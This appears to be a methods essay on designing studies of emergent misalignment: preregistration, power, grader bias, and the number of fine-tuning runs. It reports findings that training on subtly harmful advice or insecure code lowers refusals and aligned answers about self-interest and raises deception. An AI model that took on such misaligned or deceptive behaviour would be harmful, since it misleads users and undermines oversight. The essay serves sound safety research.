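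Before collecting answers, the researcher should publish the texts, the answer coding, the main comparison and the smallest effect of interest. The smallest effect of interest should depend on how the model will be used. If a city uses a model to sort 1,000 complaints, a shift of 5 percentage points changes about 50 outcomes, which may be enough to matter. The researcher should also publish any moderator in advance, along with the expected direction of the difference.

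With 60 pairs and 50 answers per wording, the standard error is 1.8 points. A study has 80% power for an effect 2.8 times its standard error, so this one can detect a shift of about 5 points. It can also produce an informative null result. If the average shift is 1 point with a 90% interval from −2 to 4, the data exclude an effect of 5 points at the usual 5% level. If the shift is 3 points with an interval from 0 to 6, the researcher should report the study as inconclusive.

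Kaplan reports such limits for every important null result, which is much more useful than writing that a difference "was not significant". However, the 5-point reference value wasn't formally fixed before the measurements.

If the model answers in free text, the study will probably need a model grader. The grader may rate a reply that repeats the war metaphor as harsher than one that recommends the same policy without it. People who can't see which version of the prompt produced each reply should therefore label a sample from every version, and the researcher should compare the grader's errors between versions.

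Kaplan's grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies again, but a grader can make the same mistake every time. Kaplan argues that constant mistakes cancel out when comparing models, which is true only if the grader is equally likely to make them in both groups. The check on this was also fairly limited, covering 60 replies, of which Kaplan labelled 20 and an AI assistant labelled all 60.

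Hu and colleagues checked each condition separately, which is better practice, but their sample was too small to settle the question. Their grader's false-positive rates were 1 of 34 samples and 7 of 63, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study should therefore plan the number of labels as carefully as the number of answers.

If early results suggested the hypothesis, the final test needs new texts. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that harmful training reduced a model's aligned answers about self-interest by about 18 points. Kaplan chose self-interest for the main study because it had shown one of the clearest changes. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points. Some of the first drop was probably luck, as is often true of the largest early results.

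Finally, another team should repeat the study with its own texts and, ideally, other models. Rerunning only the original prompts can confirm that those texts change those answers, but it can't show whether other war metaphors would have the same effect.

### A design for a training study

Kaplan's study is also a good starting point for training experiments. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The main comparison was with the same model trained only on correct answers to the same questions. This control was important because training on correct advice lowered Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points. A comparison with the untrained model would have made that drop look like an effect of the harmful advice.

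A study of metaphor could use metaphorical and literal versions of the same harmful advice, with the same questions, number of examples and amount of training. The versions should also be similar in length, since Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length could make a model seem to recover almost at once. Raters who don't know the hypothesis could then check that the versions are equally harmful, clear and specific, a check that Hu and colleagues' masked texts might have failed. Training two more models on good advice, one in each style, would show whether metaphor changes the answers without harmful content.

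The first test after training should be on medicine itself, to check that both models have learned the harmful lesson equally well. Kaplan tested what the models had learned with 240 new medical questions.

The study also needs training data known to cause broad misalignment in the model being tested. Insecure code had no clear effect on most of the open-weight models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, so a null result for metaphor in one of those models would be very weak evidence that metaphor has no effect.

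Studies should also test reasoning models with written reasoning both on and off, because a model can show almost no change in one setting and a large change in the other. Kaplan's Qwen3.5-9B did this when three-quarters of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning on, its rate of aligned answers about self-interest was only 1 point below the control's. With reasoning off, it was 30 points below.

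The number of training runs is as important as the number of texts. Suppose there are m pairs of training sets, r runs on each set, q test questions and n answers to each question from every model. Leaving out interactions between these sources, the variance of the average effect is approximately:

τ²/m + 2ω²/(mr) + κ²/q + 2σ²/(mrqn)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between pairs of training sets, ω is the standard deviation between runs on the same data, and κ is the standard deviation of the effect between test questions. The next table uses τ = 5, ω = 4 and κ = 15 points, and each model answers 100 questions 10 times. The value of ω is roughly what Fraser and colleagues' most variable case implies, while the values of τ and κ are invented.

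| Pairs of training sets | Runs per set | Total runs | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 7.0 |

*Half the width of a 95% interval, treating the variances as known.*

In the two-run design, collecting 100 times as many answers would reduce the margin only from 15.7 to 15.1 points. Training on six different pairs is better than repeating one pair six times, because each new pair also brings new random choices during training. Having to estimate the variation from only six pairs would widen the margin to about 9 points.

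Six pairs is also a sensible minimum because a simple test of direction can't reach the 0.05 threshold with fewer. If the wording had no effect, all the differences would point the same way 3% of the time with six pairs and 6% of the time with five. A researcher with only one pair of training sets needs at least four runs on each. If every run on one set scores higher than every run on the other, the two-tailed p-value is 0.03 with four runs per set, but 0.10 with three.

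Before claiming that the change lasts, the researcher should then train all the models further on the same harmless data and test them again. Developers often train a model in several stages, so an effect that vanishes at the next stage may never reach users. To support a claim about values, the researcher should also run the tests of trade-offs and actions on every trained copy.

### Is repeated training too expensive?

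Repeating training runs is often impractical for the largest models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, with one run for each combination, or 104 runs in total. They explain that repeats would have required much more computing power, and acknowledge that their uncertainty estimates therefore leave out much of the variation between runs.

Whether this is a serious weakness depends on the claim. Domingues and colleagues found that the increase in deception was particularly consistent across models. That is fairly good evidence for a general pattern, because the models were trained separately. Their design is less suited to showing that one model is more vulnerable than another. They also found no clear relationship with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant one. Both studies ran each model so few times that it is hard to know how much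 of the disagreement is real.

With the same number of runs, Domingues and colleagues could have tested 26 combinations four times each. They would have learned more about each combination but less about how widely the effects occur. A researcher who wants to make a general claim should usually spread the runs across models and training sets, while one who wants to compare two specific models should run those two repeatedly.

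Even a little repetition can prevent a serious mistake. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of the same training recipe on a model with 35 billion parameters. Two scored close to 76% and the third scored 68.7%, a larger gap than any change to the data or recipe had produced. One additional training run was enough to show that differences between single runs were not reliable evidence that any of those changes had worked.

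Three runs are still too few to measure the variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Researchers also can't assume that every outcome varies equally. All three models kept their written reasoning in Greek, as intended, but their accuracy differed.

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, a single run is enough to show a gain in speed if the researcher has timed repeated batches, but not a 2-point gain in accuracy, because runs can easily differ by more than that. Showing that wording affects misalignment also takes more than one run, for the same reason.

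A team that can afford only one run can still publish a useful result if it describes it as a difference between two trained models. Other teams can then decide whether it is worth the cost of repeating. Smaller models make repeats cheaper, but they are an imperfect substitute because insecure code often had little or no effect on them in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

### When is a precaution enough?

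In safety work, missing a real danger can be much worse than raising a false alarm. A developer who waits for six pairs of training sets and an independent replication may release a harmful model in the meantime. This is a strong objection to requiring that a claim meet the standards above before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't weaken them as standards for accepting the claim as true.

A precaution makes sense if its cost is less than the probability of the danger multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent. Suppose an extra safety test costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 50 units if a suspected effect is real. The developer should run the test if the probability of the effect is above 2%. At 10%, the test is clearly worth running, even though the effect is nine times more likely to be absent than present. The developer could then reasonably say "We ran an extra test because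 metaphors might matter," but not "Metaphors cause misalignment."

Researchers can also use more test questions so that a study misses fewer dangers. Kaplan notes that a monitor should have more than 80% power if missing a real effect is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting the same effect with 90% power requires about a third more questions than with 80%, and 95% power requires about two-thirds more.

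An easier option is to raise the p-value threshold, which catches more real causes but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 features of its training data, of which 10 cause harm. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, it would expect to find 8 of the 10 and raise 4 or 5 false alarms. At 0.20, it would expect to find about 9 but raise 18 false alarms. The higher threshold is reasonable for choosing what to investigate next, but bad for compiling a list of known causes, because about two-thirds of the entries would be wrong.

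False alarms can also reduce safety. If a developer removes metaphors from the training data in the belief that they spread misalignment, the harmful advice may remain in plain language. Hu and colleagues' result would justify checking any model fine-tuned on questionable advice, using questions on many subjects and in several formats. These checks would help whether the result is explained by the metaphors, the information lost through masking, or the harmful advice itself.
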